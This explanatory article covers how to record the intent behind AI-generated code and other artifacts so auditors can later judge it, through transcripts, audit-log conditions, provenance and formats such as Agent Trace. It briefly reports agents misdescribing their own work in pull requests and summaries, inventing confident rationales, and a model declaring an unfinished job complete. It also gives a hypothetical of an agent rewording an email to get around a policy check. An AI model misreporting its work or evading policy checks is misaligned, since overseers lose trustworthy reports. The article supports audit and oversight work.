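# Recording the Intent Behind AI-Generated Work for Later Audit

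## Why an AI-made output does not show what was intended

An intent record is everything people keep about the purpose of a piece of work that an AI system produced. It can include the instructions they gave the system, a specification (a written statement of what the work must do and how to tell whether it does), the reasons for design decisions, a log of the system's reasoning, and the approvals. The work itself, called the artifact, may be a program, a document, a dataset or an analysis. Its intent is what the people responsible wanted it to do, within what limits, and why.

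The record matters most to an auditor, a person or system that later judges the artifact without having helped make it. Most of the evidence comes from software, where developers already hand whole tasks to AI systems. They also use version control, which stores every saved change to a project with its date, its author and a short message. This preserves the code in great detail, but much less of what anyone wanted from it.

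### How a session turns instructions into code

An AI agent is a program that connects a language model to tools, so that the model's output can change files and run commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final reply or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a call, the program carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle can run hundreds of times before the model returns a final reply.

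The developer's request is only one item in that prompt. Codex precedes it with definitions of the available tools, instructions specific to the model, a description of which folders the agent may write to, and standing instructions gathered from several files. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, works similarly. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the program also adds its own reminders to the conversation, which can explain why the agent follows a rule the user never wrote, such as adding a co-author line to a saved change. An auditor who finds only the developer's request therefore has only part of what the model received.

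Developers usually instruct an AI repeatedly as the work proceeds. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) presents the development history of a 21,000-line tool that recovers undocumented message formats from Apple's compiled programs. Anthropic's Claude models wrote all of the code, following 678 instructions over 25 sessions, and the project ended in 210 commits (changes saved to version control). In one instruction, the user required the tool to be portable across different programs. In another, the user warned that the reference files "are not ground truth". In a third, the user recalled an earlier discussion that had settled a naming question as cosmetic, and told Claude to find that conversation and confirm it. Someone reading the finished code could at best guess at these instructions.

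### What remains when the session ends

A session mainly produces the files that the agent wrote or edited. The agent also writes a closing message, which can be as short as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The developer or the agent then commits the change with a message and, in many projects, opens a pull request, which proposes merging the change and includes a written description. The code, the commit message and the description reach everyone who works on the project.

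The session transcript, which records the prompts, replies, tool calls and results in order, is normally not included with the output. Claude Code writes it to a plain text file on the developer's machine, and a default setting had deleted some of Leith's transcripts before he noticed. The research dataset *SWE-chat* (2026) collects logs from projects that chose to store them alongside the code. Those logs contain the user's prompts, the assistant's responses, the tool calls and their results, and "thinking traces", the text that a model writes while working toward an answer.

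Leith examined 105 occasions on which Claude generated code and the tests then ran. On 15 of them, the tests exposed a genuine error that Claude corrected before committing anything: eight errors were in the tests themselves, four were in the program, and three arose because a correct change had left older tests out of date. These episodes appear in the transcript but leave no trace in the commit history. The rate may differ elsewhere, since this is one project with one user, but other commit histories will also omit errors corrected before a commit. They will also omit approaches that the agent tried and abandoned before the commit, along with the reasons for abandoning them.

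An agent's own descriptions of its work can be wrong or incomplete. Reviewers use pull request descriptions as statements of intent, but *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) points out that agents generate these without human oversight and that they can misdescribe the code. In Leith's project, about 94% of the simple factual statements in Claude's replies proved accurate, as did around 90% of its explanations of how something worked or why it had failed, but roughly one in four or five replies contained at least one inaccuracy. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes work under a quality standard that requires someone other than the originator to verify each change. It reports that AI-written summaries of the session logs abbreviated or obscured the agent's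 actual decisions, and it recommends standing instructions that tell the agent to preserve the critical ones.

Even a complete transcript needs careful reading. Codex receives the model's reasoning as a short summary plus an encrypted block that only the provider's server can decrypt. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Codex and Claude Code replace it with a condensed version. Anthropic warns that this may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation. The stored transcript can therefore contain an instruction that the model no longer had when it wrote the disputed code.

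### What the agent did, what people wanted, and why this way

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to stop failed payments from piling up. The agent writes code that tries a payment three times and then drops it. Eleven months later, customers report missing payments, and an auditor has to judge the code.

The auditor can easily establish what the code does by reading the three attempts and the discarding step in the source, then running the program to confirm them.

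The code does not show what the developer wanted. "Piling up" might have meant a queue so long that it delayed other payments, a list of failures that staff had to clear by hand, or customers whose money never arrived. Dropping the payment shortens the queue and the list but makes things worse for the customers. The code would be identical in all three cases. A passing test would not help much either if the agent derived it from the same short instruction, because it would confirm only that the payment disappears after the third attempt.

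The code also doesn't show why this solution was chosen over others. It attempts the payment three times rather than ten, then drops it, when it could have set it aside for a person to look at. The developer may have asked for exactly this halfway through the session, the payment provider may have limited the number of attempts, or the model may have produced a common pattern that no human ever considered. How an auditor should judge the code depends on which of these happened, and the code is consistent with all of them.

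*Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (2026) gives a similar example, but one in which the reason was recorded. An engineer and an agent are reworking how a system resends notifications that failed to arrive. Midway, the engineer interrupts to rule out retrying after a fixed delay, because all the waiting messages would hit the receiving service at once as it recovers. The agent switches to increasing delays with random variation. The merged code shows the new delays but not the engineer's reason for them, which is in a single interruption in the transcript.

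Developers had trouble with these questions long before AI agents. In *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007) watched seventeen developers at Microsoft and listed the questions they tried to answer, including what the program is supposed to do and why someone implemented it in a particular way. Both were among the questions that developers most often had to put off, frequently because the only person who knew the answer was unavailable.

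Written records of code changes often omit the reasons for them. For *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) took 63 commits from five open-source Java projects, all from 2021 or earlier, and read the related commit messages, issue reports, pull requests, reviews and code comments. They found a stated goal for 61 commits and a stated need, the reason the change was necessary, for 34. They found alternatives that the developers had considered and not used for nine commits, and constraints on the solution for none. The figure for goals overstates how much intent was recorded, because the study also counts a plain description of the change as a goal. For example, one commit message in a networking library reads "Dropping ALPN support", which names only the feature that was removed. A reader has to find two separate issue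 reports to learn that the feature triggered crashes on some Android phones. Sun and colleagues left out chat and mailing lists, which may have contained more of the reasoning, though an auditor years later would often lack those too.

Scientific work has the same problem, and a wrong instruction there can do as much damage as wrong code. Code that correctly implements a mistaken request looks sound when read on its own. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends that projects publish their agent instruction files and full transcripts, partly so that later researchers can search the original prompts for misconceptions that led to an incorrect method in the software. The paper acknowledges that many developers had no tools for recording their prompts when they began, or did not expect the prompts to be worth keeping.

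### Storey's three kinds of debt

Margaret-Anne Storey, who studies software engineering at the University of Victoria, calls this missing material "intent debt". *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) starts with a student team that built a product quickly but came to a halt in week eight, when simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when questioned further, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions, and they had not written down their reasons.

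Programmers have long used the term technical debt for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Storey adds two other kinds of debt. Cognitive debt is the loss of a team's shared understanding of its system. According to *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026), a practical sign of it is that nobody can confidently explain how the system works or predict the effect of a change. Intent debt is the absence of written goals, constraints and reasons. The documents around the code, such as requirements, decision records and specifications, may omit them, or nobody may have written those documents at all.

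The last two are easy to confuse. A practitioner asked Storey how a project could have high intent debt if everyone on it already understood what they were doing and why. In *The Missing Stop Sign*, Storey (2026) answers with the example of a rural Irish crossroads from her childhood, which had no stop signs because the locals knew who had right of way. This worked until a driver arrived from out of town. Similarly, a small team can carry its intent in conversation and shared memory. A colleague can recover it by asking them, but won't find it in the project itself. On the day of the commit, the payment code could have been tidy and well understood by its developer, with no written reason for it anywhere.

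Storey's advice to capture intent when a decision is made follows from this. She argues that recovering intent later can be difficult and sometimes impossible, whereas a team can still clean up messy code years afterwards. She supports this with an argument and a classroom case, not measurements, but the argument is strong. Discarded alternatives, assumptions and constraints leave no trace in the code, so inspecting it cannot recover them, and the counts by Sun and colleagues show that people rarely write them down elsewhere.

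Storey reports that some practitioners disagree. In their view, how a system came to be as it is does not matter, because the work is to decide what to change next and people can reconstruct whatever they need for that. This is often reasonable for maintenance. A team can choose a better policy for failed payments without knowing why the old one stopped at three attempts. But an auditor needs to know what the developer actually wanted, and a plausible reconstruction of what they might have wanted is not evidence of that.

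### What changes when an agent does the work

Human programmers have generally been poor at writing down their reasons. LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006), in *Maintaining Mental Models*, surveyed and interviewed developers at Microsoft and found that they kept most of their knowledge of the code in their heads. To understand unfamiliar code, they explored it first and, when that failed, asked a teammate. Design documents did not adequately explain the reasons behind the code. This worked, to the extent that it did, because the code's author was usually available to ask.

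When an agent writes code, there may be nobody who can explain why it made a particular decision. The developer who gave the instruction may remember the complaint about failed payments but may never have considered whether to drop a payment after the third attempt. A new Claude Code session starts without the conversation history of earlier ones, so it can only read the code and propose a reason, as any other newcomer could. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by working developers. In one, the writer warns that an AI asked for a rationale may "invent a confident-sounding reason", and considers this worse than an admission of ignorance. Another writer says that a departing engineer leaves behind notes, messages and memories, while the knowledge in a session's context is gone when the session ends. That is an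 overstatement if somebody has kept the transcript. These are practitioners' opinions, and the review does not estimate how common the experience is.

The other change is speed. Storey notes that AI systems can now generate code faster than developers can read or understand it. Several of the accounts that Tavantzis and colleagues collected describe having more code than time to review it, and reviewers looking less closely as a result. *Intent Formalization* (2026) traces how the human role has shrunk. Early coding assistants suggested a line or a small block, and the developer checked each suggestion before accepting it, so someone who knew the intent compared the code with it as the code was written. Developers who describe a goal and let the agent handle the rest have become supervisors, and in many cases simply consumers of the result. If they accept the code without reading it, an auditor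 months later may be the first person to compare it with what they wanted.

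## What a record must contain for an audit question to be answerable

The record limits what the auditor can find out. A question is decidable from the record if the record's fields are enough to answer it. Storing more material does not help if it leaves out the one fact the answer depends on, such as whether a person agreed to a step before the agent took it.

### The five parts of a verdict

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) work out what an auditor needs to reach a verdict on an AI agent's action. In their example, a company's agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later, the recipient points out that the email disclosed information the agent should have left out. The auditor has to establish what happened, whether it complied with the company's policy, and who was responsible.

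The verdict V = (s, c, ν, r, σ) has five parts, and each depends on a condition that the record must meet.

| Part of the verdict | Condition | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| The action (s) | Action recoverability | Every action that matters, in enough detail to reconstruct it |
| Its context (c) | Lifecycle coverage | The phases around the action, such as retries, approvals and handovers to other agents |
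| Compliance with a stated rule (ν) | Policy checkability | Every fact that the rule refers to |
| The responsible party (r) | Responsibility attribution | The chain from the component that acted back to whoever started the task |
| The integrity guarantee (σ) | Evidence integrity | Protection that lets an auditor detect later changes, such as a digital signature |

A log can meet most of these conditions without showing who initiated an action. Suppose an agent hands a task to a second agent, which uses an outside tool that returns sensitive data. If the log contains only the second agent's call, the auditor can't tell that the first agent delegated the task. For this reason, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for controlling agents in live use, stores each decision with its full chain of delegation and the policy clauses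 that produced it.

An auditor who knows the chain must still determine how much responsibility each party bears. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat responsibility as depending partly on causal contribution, κ = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]. This is the probability of the harm ω given the actual course of events τ, minus its probability in a version of events without party p's decisions. They acknowledge that this number cannot be observed directly, and suggest approximating it from execution records and by replaying events with something changed. Responsibility also depends on what the party knew, or should reasonably have known, beforehand. A developer who read the payment code before approving it could have foreseen that payments would go missing, while one who saw only the agent's closing message may not have foreseen it. An auditor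 could still ask whether a reasonable person in that role would have looked further. The auditor can assess foreseeability only if the record shows what the developer saw.

The five conditions rest on an argument about what a verdict consists of. Nian and colleagues have not yet used them in a complete audit of a deployed system, and they do not formally prove that five are enough.

### Coverage, fidelity and the steps before the final action

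Nian and colleagues measure action recoverability in two ways. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the share of needed fields that the log preserves, averaged over the logged actions.

Suppose an agent queries a database ten times, and an auditor needs five facts about each query: the tool, the text of the query, the data it returned, the caller and any approval. A log that records only the tool's name for all ten queries has 100% coverage and 20% fidelity, so the auditor knows that the agent used the database ten times but cannot tell what it looked up. If the log instead records all five facts for only four of the queries, it has 40% coverage and 100% fidelity. The auditor can then reconstruct those four queries but may not know that the other six took place.

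Even a complete and accurate entry for the final action can mislead if the log omits the steps that led to it. In the email example, the log might show in full that the agent queried the customer records and then sent the email, but omit that the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent changed the text and tried again, and a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, the auditor cannot tell a routine email from an attempt to get around the policy. According to Nian and colleagues, existing tools for tracing agents rarely represent retries, approvals and handovers as separate phases.

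Refusals and abandoned attempts matter even more when the question is about intent. If the developer had rejected a first version of the payment code because it left staff with a list of failures to clear, that rejection would reveal a limit that the final code does not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers of agents to log rejected plans, how the agent broke down its goal, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions, in addition to inputs, tool calls and outcomes.

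Lifecycle phase coverage is the share of these phases that the auditor can identify from the log, and gap burden is the amount of activity in the missing phases. A log that lacks one phase in ten may be missing a single step or a thousand. Even with both measures, if a log contains no approval phase, the auditor may not know whether nobody gave approval or nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues leave this problem open, but suggest that explicit entries marking the start and end of each phase may be necessary.

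### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Take the rule that an agent may use a deployment tool, which puts new code into live use, only after a user has approved that version. Here are two possible logs of the same session.

| Time | Short log | Longer log |
|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | | Agent reads the payment module; full contents stored |
| 10:02 | | Agent edits the module; text before and after stored |
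| 10:03 | | Agent runs 38 tests; full output stored |
| 10:04 | Agent asks to deploy version 4f1 | |
| 10:05 | User Maria approves version 4f1 | |
| 10:06 | Agent deploys version 4f1 | Agent deploys version 4f1; arguments, duration and server's reply stored |
| 10:07 | | Agent checks the live service; 200 replies stored |

With the short log, a program can confirm that a user approved version 4f1 before the agent deployed it, so the agent complied. If Maria had refused, the same fields would show a violation. The longer log is far more detailed but has no field for approvals, so an auditor can't tell whether Maria approved the deployment or even knew about it, no matter how many more entries of the same kind are added.

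Nian and colleagues state this as their Proposition 1. Let π be a rule, F(π) the set of fields it requires, and S(π) the steps whose records could help to decide it, of which there must be at least one. Let R(s) be the fields about step s that an auditor can recover from the log L. In slightly simplified notation, the proposition is:

If some field f in F(π) is missing from R(s) for every step s in S(π), then π(L) = ⊥.

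The symbol ⊥ stands for "undecidable", meaning that the log establishes neither compliance nor violation. The proof is that an auditor needs every field in F(π) to decide the rule, and each must come from the record of some relevant step. If a required field f is missing from all of those records, the auditor cannot obtain it and so cannot decide the rule.

Nian and colleagues admit that this result is not deep, since it nearly follows from what "required" means. A lemma in a follow-up from the same group, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026), makes the reason clearer. If two histories leave the same log, but Maria approved the deployment in only one of them, any method that reads only the log must return the same answer for both. "Complied" would be wrong for one history and "violated" for the other, so the only safe answer is "undecidable".

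Under the proposition, a missing field prevents a decision, but a field's presence does not guarantee one. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with constructed records for a firm whose policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. A separate server, outside the agent's control, must record the approval together with the recipient and a digital fingerprint of the file. For one email, the agent's log shows that someone clicked a confirmation in its chat window, but the server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no approval, so the email violates the policy. For another email, the server's log for that hour was lost, so the auditor cannot decide whether the policy was violated. A missing approval counts as a violation only if the auditor has a complete log in which it should have appeared.

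The record should show who or what wrote each entry, because an entry that reads "user approved" is weaker evidence if the agent wrote it than if a separate system did.

### Decision, execution and change provenance

An auditor may be unable to tell what a piece of work relied on even if it satisfied every approval rule. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) separates three kinds of provenance, the recorded history of where something came from. Decision provenance identifies the instructions, policies and facts that governed a decision, as opposed to documents the agent only retrieved. Execution provenance links each task to evidence of its completion that someone can check without relying on the agent's word. Change provenance shows which decisions and results depend on a rule or fact that somebody later replaced. For example, if payment code stops after three attempts because the payment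 provider set that limit, change provenance would let the team find the code when the provider raises the limit.

Salas built a program called MATRIX that records these links around a language model and blocks certain steps when a link is missing. The main tests used small, invented business cases and Phi-4, a compact model from Microsoft.

In the decision provenance test, the model had to choose an action in each of five scenarios and cite the documents that governed it. The 13 available documents included drafts, expired exemptions and research notes. A standard setup, which retrieves documents and then answers, ran each scenario three times and chose the expected action in all 15 runs. In six of those runs, however, it cited documents that did not govern the case, such as a research note with no authority over a decision about biometric data. One version of MATRIX chose the expected action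 in all 15 runs and made no such citations. Another version, which applied an extra check to every scenario, wrongly accepted an irrelevant exemption in two runs. Both versions made more calls to the model than the standard setup, so the improvement may come from the additional step and not from the record-keeping.

The test of execution provenance was the approval of a new supplier, which required six tasks, one of which lacked the evidence needed to count as complete. The model had reviewed its plan beforehand, and the plan was correct, but without MATRIX it declared the whole job finished in all three runs. MATRIX kept the unfinished task open, and in a follow-up test it closed the job only after a second attempt supplied valid evidence. To test change provenance, Salas altered a privacy rule that affected one of the six tasks. The comparison system had no record of which tasks depended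 on the rule, so it safely repeated all of them, for a total of 18 over three runs, while MATRIX repeated three.

These tests show that an agent can reach the right outcome while leaving a poor account of how it got there, but they cannot show how often this happens in practice. Salas wrote the cases, supplied the dependencies that MATRIX followed, and grouped the experiments under the three kinds of provenance only after seeing the results.

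A list of required fields can cause complete records to be rejected. Salas gave MATRIX a checklist of the types of source that a case file must contain. On Salas's own cases, MATRIX stopped all 12 runs in which a required source was missing and none of the 120 in which the file was complete. Salas then tried the checklist on 30 new files, which separate AI agents had written and reviewed. MATRIX rejected all 23 incomplete files, but also all seven complete ones. The program had applied the checklist correctly, but the checklist's definition of completeness did not fit files written by others.

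### Why actions do not settle what people wanted

Nian and colleagues restrict their framework to rules that a program can check. They exclude rules such as "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer", because somebody has to judge what a piece of text would reveal.

Real regulations mix the two. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) describe a program that treats each condition in a rule as true, false or unknown, settles what it can from the log, and returns the rest to be checked when more information arrives. They applied it to the 84 clauses of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, that govern the sharing of medical information. They estimated that the program could settle every condition in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. A person has to settle other conditions, such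 as whether a hospital believed a patient's death was suspicious.

Purpose is particularly hard to establish from a record. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, ask when an auditor can tell from a log why someone acted. They imagine a hospital physician who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. The physician sends a patient's record there, which the law allows for treatment but not for profit. The auditor models the choices open to the physician and works out every sequence of actions that someone seeking the best treatment might have taken. If the logged sequence is not among them, treatment was not the purpose. For example, if the patient's first X-ray had already revealed the problem, sending the record would have contributed nothing to the diagnosis. If the X-ray was inconclusive, sending the record fits both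 treatment and profit, and the auditor cannot tell from the log which was the purpose. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes rule out a purpose but that proving one is practically impossible.

For AI-made work, even ruling a purpose out is difficult. The method assumes the person chose the best available plan, but a coding agent may do a job badly. Code that drops payments after three attempts is a poor way to make sure customers' money arrives, but the developer may still have had that purpose. The method also needs a purpose to test against, which privacy law supplied for the physician but nobody wrote down for the payment code.

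The *a2a extension* of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a specification for purchases made by AI agents, includes a sample record of a user's purpose, called an intent mandate. Its description is "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". Separate fields state that the shoes must be refundable, that the user does not need to confirm the basket, and when the mandate expires. A program can check the refund condition and the expiry time, but not whether the shoes fit, because the record does not give the size. Only a person can decide whether they are cool. AP2's later text defines two mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment, and leaves open how the agent determines what the user wants.

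Answering "Was this what they wanted?" requires a statement of purpose and someone's judgment of whether the artifact meets it. Some uncertainty will remain even then. Zhao and colleagues point out that a complete set of approvals does not show what the approver understood or intended.

### A minimum record of intent

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) is the closest existing model for such a record. It concerns decisions such as accepting a label in a dataset or releasing an image for a campaign. Brandes argues that a reader must be able to explain a decision, see how far it applies, work through it again and challenge it. From these four uses he derives ten questions that a reader should be able to answer from the record, including who decided, on what material, under which rule, and what must stay true for the decision to hold. Each question has to pass a removal test, meaning that a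 reader who had answers to only the other nine would lose one of the four uses.

None of these works lists fields for recording the intent behind an AI-made artifact. The list below is inferred from them by applying the same removal test to the questions an auditor would ask about intent. Its entries continue the payment example.

| Field | Question that is undecidable without it | Example entry |
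|---|---|---|
| Instructions as given, including corrections and standing instructions | What did people ask for, and what else did the model receive? | "Stop failed payments from piling up", plus that day's version of the project's instruction file |
| Purpose | What result did they want, and for whom? | Failed payments should not delay other customers' payments |
| Limits | What was the work not allowed to do? | Staff must not have to clear failures by hand. Whether a payment may be lost: not considered |
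| Test of success and its result | How could anyone tell whether it worked? | Other payments wait less than a minute; test output attached |
| Choices, reasons and rejected alternatives | Why this solution and not another? | Three attempts, because the provider allows no more |
| Who made each choice | Did a person decide this, or did the agent fill a gap? | Developer set the number of attempts; agent chose to drop the payment |
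| Approvals and refusals | Who agreed to which version, and what had they seen? | Developer approved version 4f1 after reading the summary but not the code |
| Conditions | When do the reasons stop applying? | If the provider changes its limit |
| Version, time and writer of each entry | Does the entry belong to this artifact, and who vouches for it? | Version 4f1; agent wrote the summary, code-hosting server logged the approval |

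The list leaves out two of Brandes's questions. One is whether someone can repeat the decision. If an agent ran again and produced different code, that would not change what people had wanted from the first version. The other is where a reader can challenge the decision, which an organisation can usually state once for all its work. The list requires reasons but not the model's full reasoning log. That log may be a source of reasons, but judging its reliability requires separate evidence.

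A record's fields must be informative as well as filled in. A purpose field that reads "improve payment handling" would pass a format check but be useless to an auditor, and commit messages often have the same problem. Brandes introduced single defects into three invented records, producing 164 faulty versions, and ran a standard format check on them. The check rejected all 51 versions that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113, which had faults such as empty answers or references to evidence that the record did not list. He also examined 25 real statements in which online platforms explained why they had restricted a user's content or account. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, though this count is approximate because a language model coded the statements and Brandes checked its work.

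Nobody has tested this list on real projects, and the failure of Salas's checklist is a reason to expect that parts of it will need to change for other kinds of work. For example, a dataset may need a field for uses its makers did not intend, and a short script may not need all nine fields.

"Not considered" is worth recording even though it looks like an admission of failure. In the example, it lets the auditor conclude that dropping payments served the stated purpose, that the agent chose to do it, and that nobody had accepted the loss of customers' money. If the field were blank, the auditor could not tell whether the developer had overlooked the question or settled it in an unrecorded conversation.

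## How instructions and sessions are linked to the output

An auditor who asks about one line of the payment code needs the instructions that led to it, which could be in any of hundreds of sessions. The program that runs the agent can record the link between the line and its instructions while the agent works, but it cannot record a decision that the developer made in a meeting and never typed.

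### What the agent's software can capture

Claude Code can run a hook, a small program chosen by the developer, at fixed points in a session. According to Anthropic's documentation, these include the start and end of the session, when the user submits a prompt, and before and after nearly every tool call. Each time, the hook receives the session's identifier, the location of the transcript file, the current folder and the permission mode. If the agent is writing a file, the hook also receives the file's path and the new text. The permission mode is useful evidence about approvals because "acceptEdits" or "bypassPermissions" means the developer had let the agent edit files without asking each time.

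None of these fields contains the reason for the edit, but the hook can store the transcript's location next to the change so that an auditor can look for the reason in the transcript.

Git AI builds its records from such hooks. It is an open-source extension to Git, the most widely used version control system, and is now part of OpenAI. After each tool call that edits or writes a file or runs a command, Git AI compares the project with its previous state and marks the changed lines as the agent's. If the developer edits a file between the agent's runs, Git AI marks the edited lines as human. It keeps the marks in a folder inside the project until the developer commits the work. It then combines them into one list and attaches it to the commit as a Git note, which is text that Git stores alongside a commit without altering it.

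For the payment code, the note might show that one session wrote lines 40 to 52 and another wrote line 53. Below that, it would list each session's agent, model, human author and transcript link. The transcripts stay outside Git, on the developer's machine or on a server.

Git AI uses an agent's tool calls to identify which lines the agent wrote. This is more reliable than guessing afterwards from the code's style, but it covers only agents that have the hooks. If a developer pastes in code from a chatbot in a web browser, no hook runs, and the lines would count as human-written.

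### Agent Trace

A record is easier to use if different tools write it in the same format. In January, the company behind the Cursor code editor published a draft of such a format, *Agent Trace* (2026), as version 0.1.0. In its own *Agent Trace* (2026), published in April, the consultancy Thoughtworks listed the format as a technology to assess and reported early interest from teams.

| Field | Required? | Contents |
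|---|---|---|
| Version, identifier, timestamp | Yes | The version of the format, a unique identifier for the record, and the time of recording |
| Files | Yes | The path of each file, the conversations that contributed to it, and the first and last line of each range they produced |
| Revision | No | The commit that the line numbers refer to |
| Tool | No | The name and version of the agent program |
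| Contributor | No | Human, AI, mixed or unknown, with the model's name |
| Conversation link | No | Where to find the conversation that produced the lines |
| Related links | No | Where to find, for example, the session or a single prompt |
| Content hash | No | A short code calculated from the text of a range |
| Metadata | No | Anything else a tool's maker wants to add |

A record for the payment code could look like this, with invented values and a shortened commit identifier:

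```json
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "3b1f0c52-8d4e-4a6b-9c1d-2e7f5a90b816",
  "timestamp": "2026-01-30T10:02:00Z",
  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "4f1..." },
  "files": [{
    "path": "src/payments.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "(link to the stored conversation)",
      "contributor": { "type": "ai" },
      "ranges": [{
        "start_line": 40,
        "end_line": 52,
        "content_hash": "murmur3:5c07d3e2"
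      }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

Suppose that the limit of three attempts is now on line 61 of the file. The auditor gets from that line to the conversation in three steps:

1. Run Git's "blame" command, which finds the commit that last changed the line. Here it is 4f1, and in that commit the line was number 45.
2. Find the trace record for commit 4f1 and the payment file.
3. Find the range that contains line 45, which is 40 to 52, and follow its link.

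The line numbers in a record refer to the file as it was at the recorded commit, so the auditor has to search for line 45, not line 61. The blame command can report both numbers.

The lookup finds the last conversation that changed the line, which may not be the one that determined its content. If a later session only renamed a variable on line 61, the lookup returns that session, and the auditor must repeat the lookup from the commit before the renaming. Removed code is even harder to trace. Cursor counts a deletion as a contribution, but a deleted line has no position in the new version of the file, so a line range cannot point to it.

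The same text always produces the same content hash, so a program can use the hash to find lines 40 to 52 after someone has moved them to another file. Changing even one character in the range will almost certainly change the hash, and the search will fail. Cursor's examples use MurmurHash, which is fast but not designed to resist deliberate forgery, so detecting tampering requires other methods, such as hash chains.

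Most of the information an auditor would want is optional in Agent Trace. Cursor's example of a minimal valid record contains only the fact that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file and the time the tool recorded this. It has no model name, commit or link to a conversation. Without the commit, the second step of the lookup fails. A valid record can therefore contain no intent, and a company could truthfully report that all its code has Agent Trace records even if an auditor could not find a single instruction behind that code.

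Even when the record links to a conversation, it does not contain the intent itself. Cursor does not define where a tool should store its records, and suggests local files, Git notes or a database. It also does not define how long the linked conversation must remain available, so the link may no longer work by the time of an audit. The "mixed" label is also ambiguous, because it covers both AI output that a person edited and a person's code that an AI edited. If the step that drops a payment carried this label, the auditor could not tell from the label whether a person or an AI had introduced it.

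The draft has at least one mistake. Its formal schema accepts only two-part version numbers, such as "1.0", so a strict checking program would reject every complete example in the specification, because they all use "0.1.0".

### When developers rewrite commits

Git identifies each commit by a hash of its contents and history. Developers often rewrite commits before merging their work. A rebase reapplies them on top of newer work, and a squash combines several into one. Both create new commits with new identifiers, so a trace record that contains the old identifier no longer matches any commit in the main history. Cursor leaves this problem to implementers of the format and expects them to try different solutions.

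One solution is to use an identifier that does not change. Jujutsu, a newer version control system, gives each change an identifier that survives a rebase, and Agent Trace accepts it in place of a commit hash. Teams that use Git can't rely on this identifier. agentdiff, which stores its data in the Agent Trace format, instead identifies each record by its own number and treats the commit hash as additional information. The record then survives a rebase, but the lookup starts from a commit, so a program still has to work out which record belongs to the new commit.

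Git AI rebuilds its notes after a rebase or squash. After a rebase, it takes the line marks from the old version of the branch and goes through the new commits in order, matching each piece of changed text to its original author. It can do this even if the developer reordered or split the code while resolving a conflict. After a squash, it merges the lists from the original commits. Its documentation lists a few operations that it does not yet handle, including Git's command for moving a file. This account comes from Git AI's developers, who give no error rate for the matching.

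### From a whole session to one message

A link to a session may leave the auditor with a lot to read. Git AI's first version recorded only the agent and the model, and a later one linked each line to a complete transcript. Cunniffe explains in *Shipping Message-level Attribution* that these links were too coarse because if one session produced 10,000 lines across dozens of files, every line led to the same transcript, which could be tens of megabytes long. Since version 1.4.0, the tool has linked each line to a specific message in the session, so the auditor can go straight to the user's request, the model's reasoning, the tool calls and the resulting edit.

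A message-level link leads to the immediate instruction, which may not be the important one. Suppose the developer wrote early in the session that staff must not have to clear failures by hand. Forty messages later, the developer wrote "now finish the error handling", and the agent added the step that drops the payment. The link leads to the later message, which contains almost nothing about why the agent chose that step. The auditor still needs the rest of the session to find the requirement that shaped the code, so message-level links are a useful index to the transcript but can't replace it.

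Cunniffe notes that even the full transcript does not show what the developer later overrode, what reviewers asked for or what happened once the code was in use.

### Prompts in commit messages and Git notes

A simpler approach is to copy the instructions into the project's history. In *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026), Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering professor, proposes adding labelled lines to the end of each commit message. These lines record the tool, the model, a summary of the task, each prompt in order, the model's reasoning and response for each prompt, the number of tokens used (tokens are the units of text that a model processes), and the role the AI played, such as generating code or fixing a bug.

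In his example, the developer asks Codex to add a small space below a title and then asks for a larger one. Unlike the finished page layout, this record shows that the developer saw a first version and found the space too small. It does not show why the developer wanted the space.

Spinellis marks both the reasoning and the responses as "often omitted". His example includes the responses but gives only the length of the reasoning, 607 tokens, so an auditor can see how much the model reasoned but not what it considered. The format also has no separate line for the standing instructions given to the model with the prompts, though a project may add one.

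This scheme puts the prompts themselves in the record, whereas Agent Trace links to them. Everyone who copies the project receives the prompts, and they remain readable if the AI provider deletes the conversation. The scheme is less precise, however, because its lines describe a whole commit. In a large commit, the auditor has to work out which prompt led to which changed line. It also takes more effort, because Spinellis suggests that developers add the lines themselves, since AI tools do not supply this information in a standard form. He allows them to leave out whatever does not apply or is not available. He also wants bots configured to add the lines to all their commits, which would leave fewer gaps.

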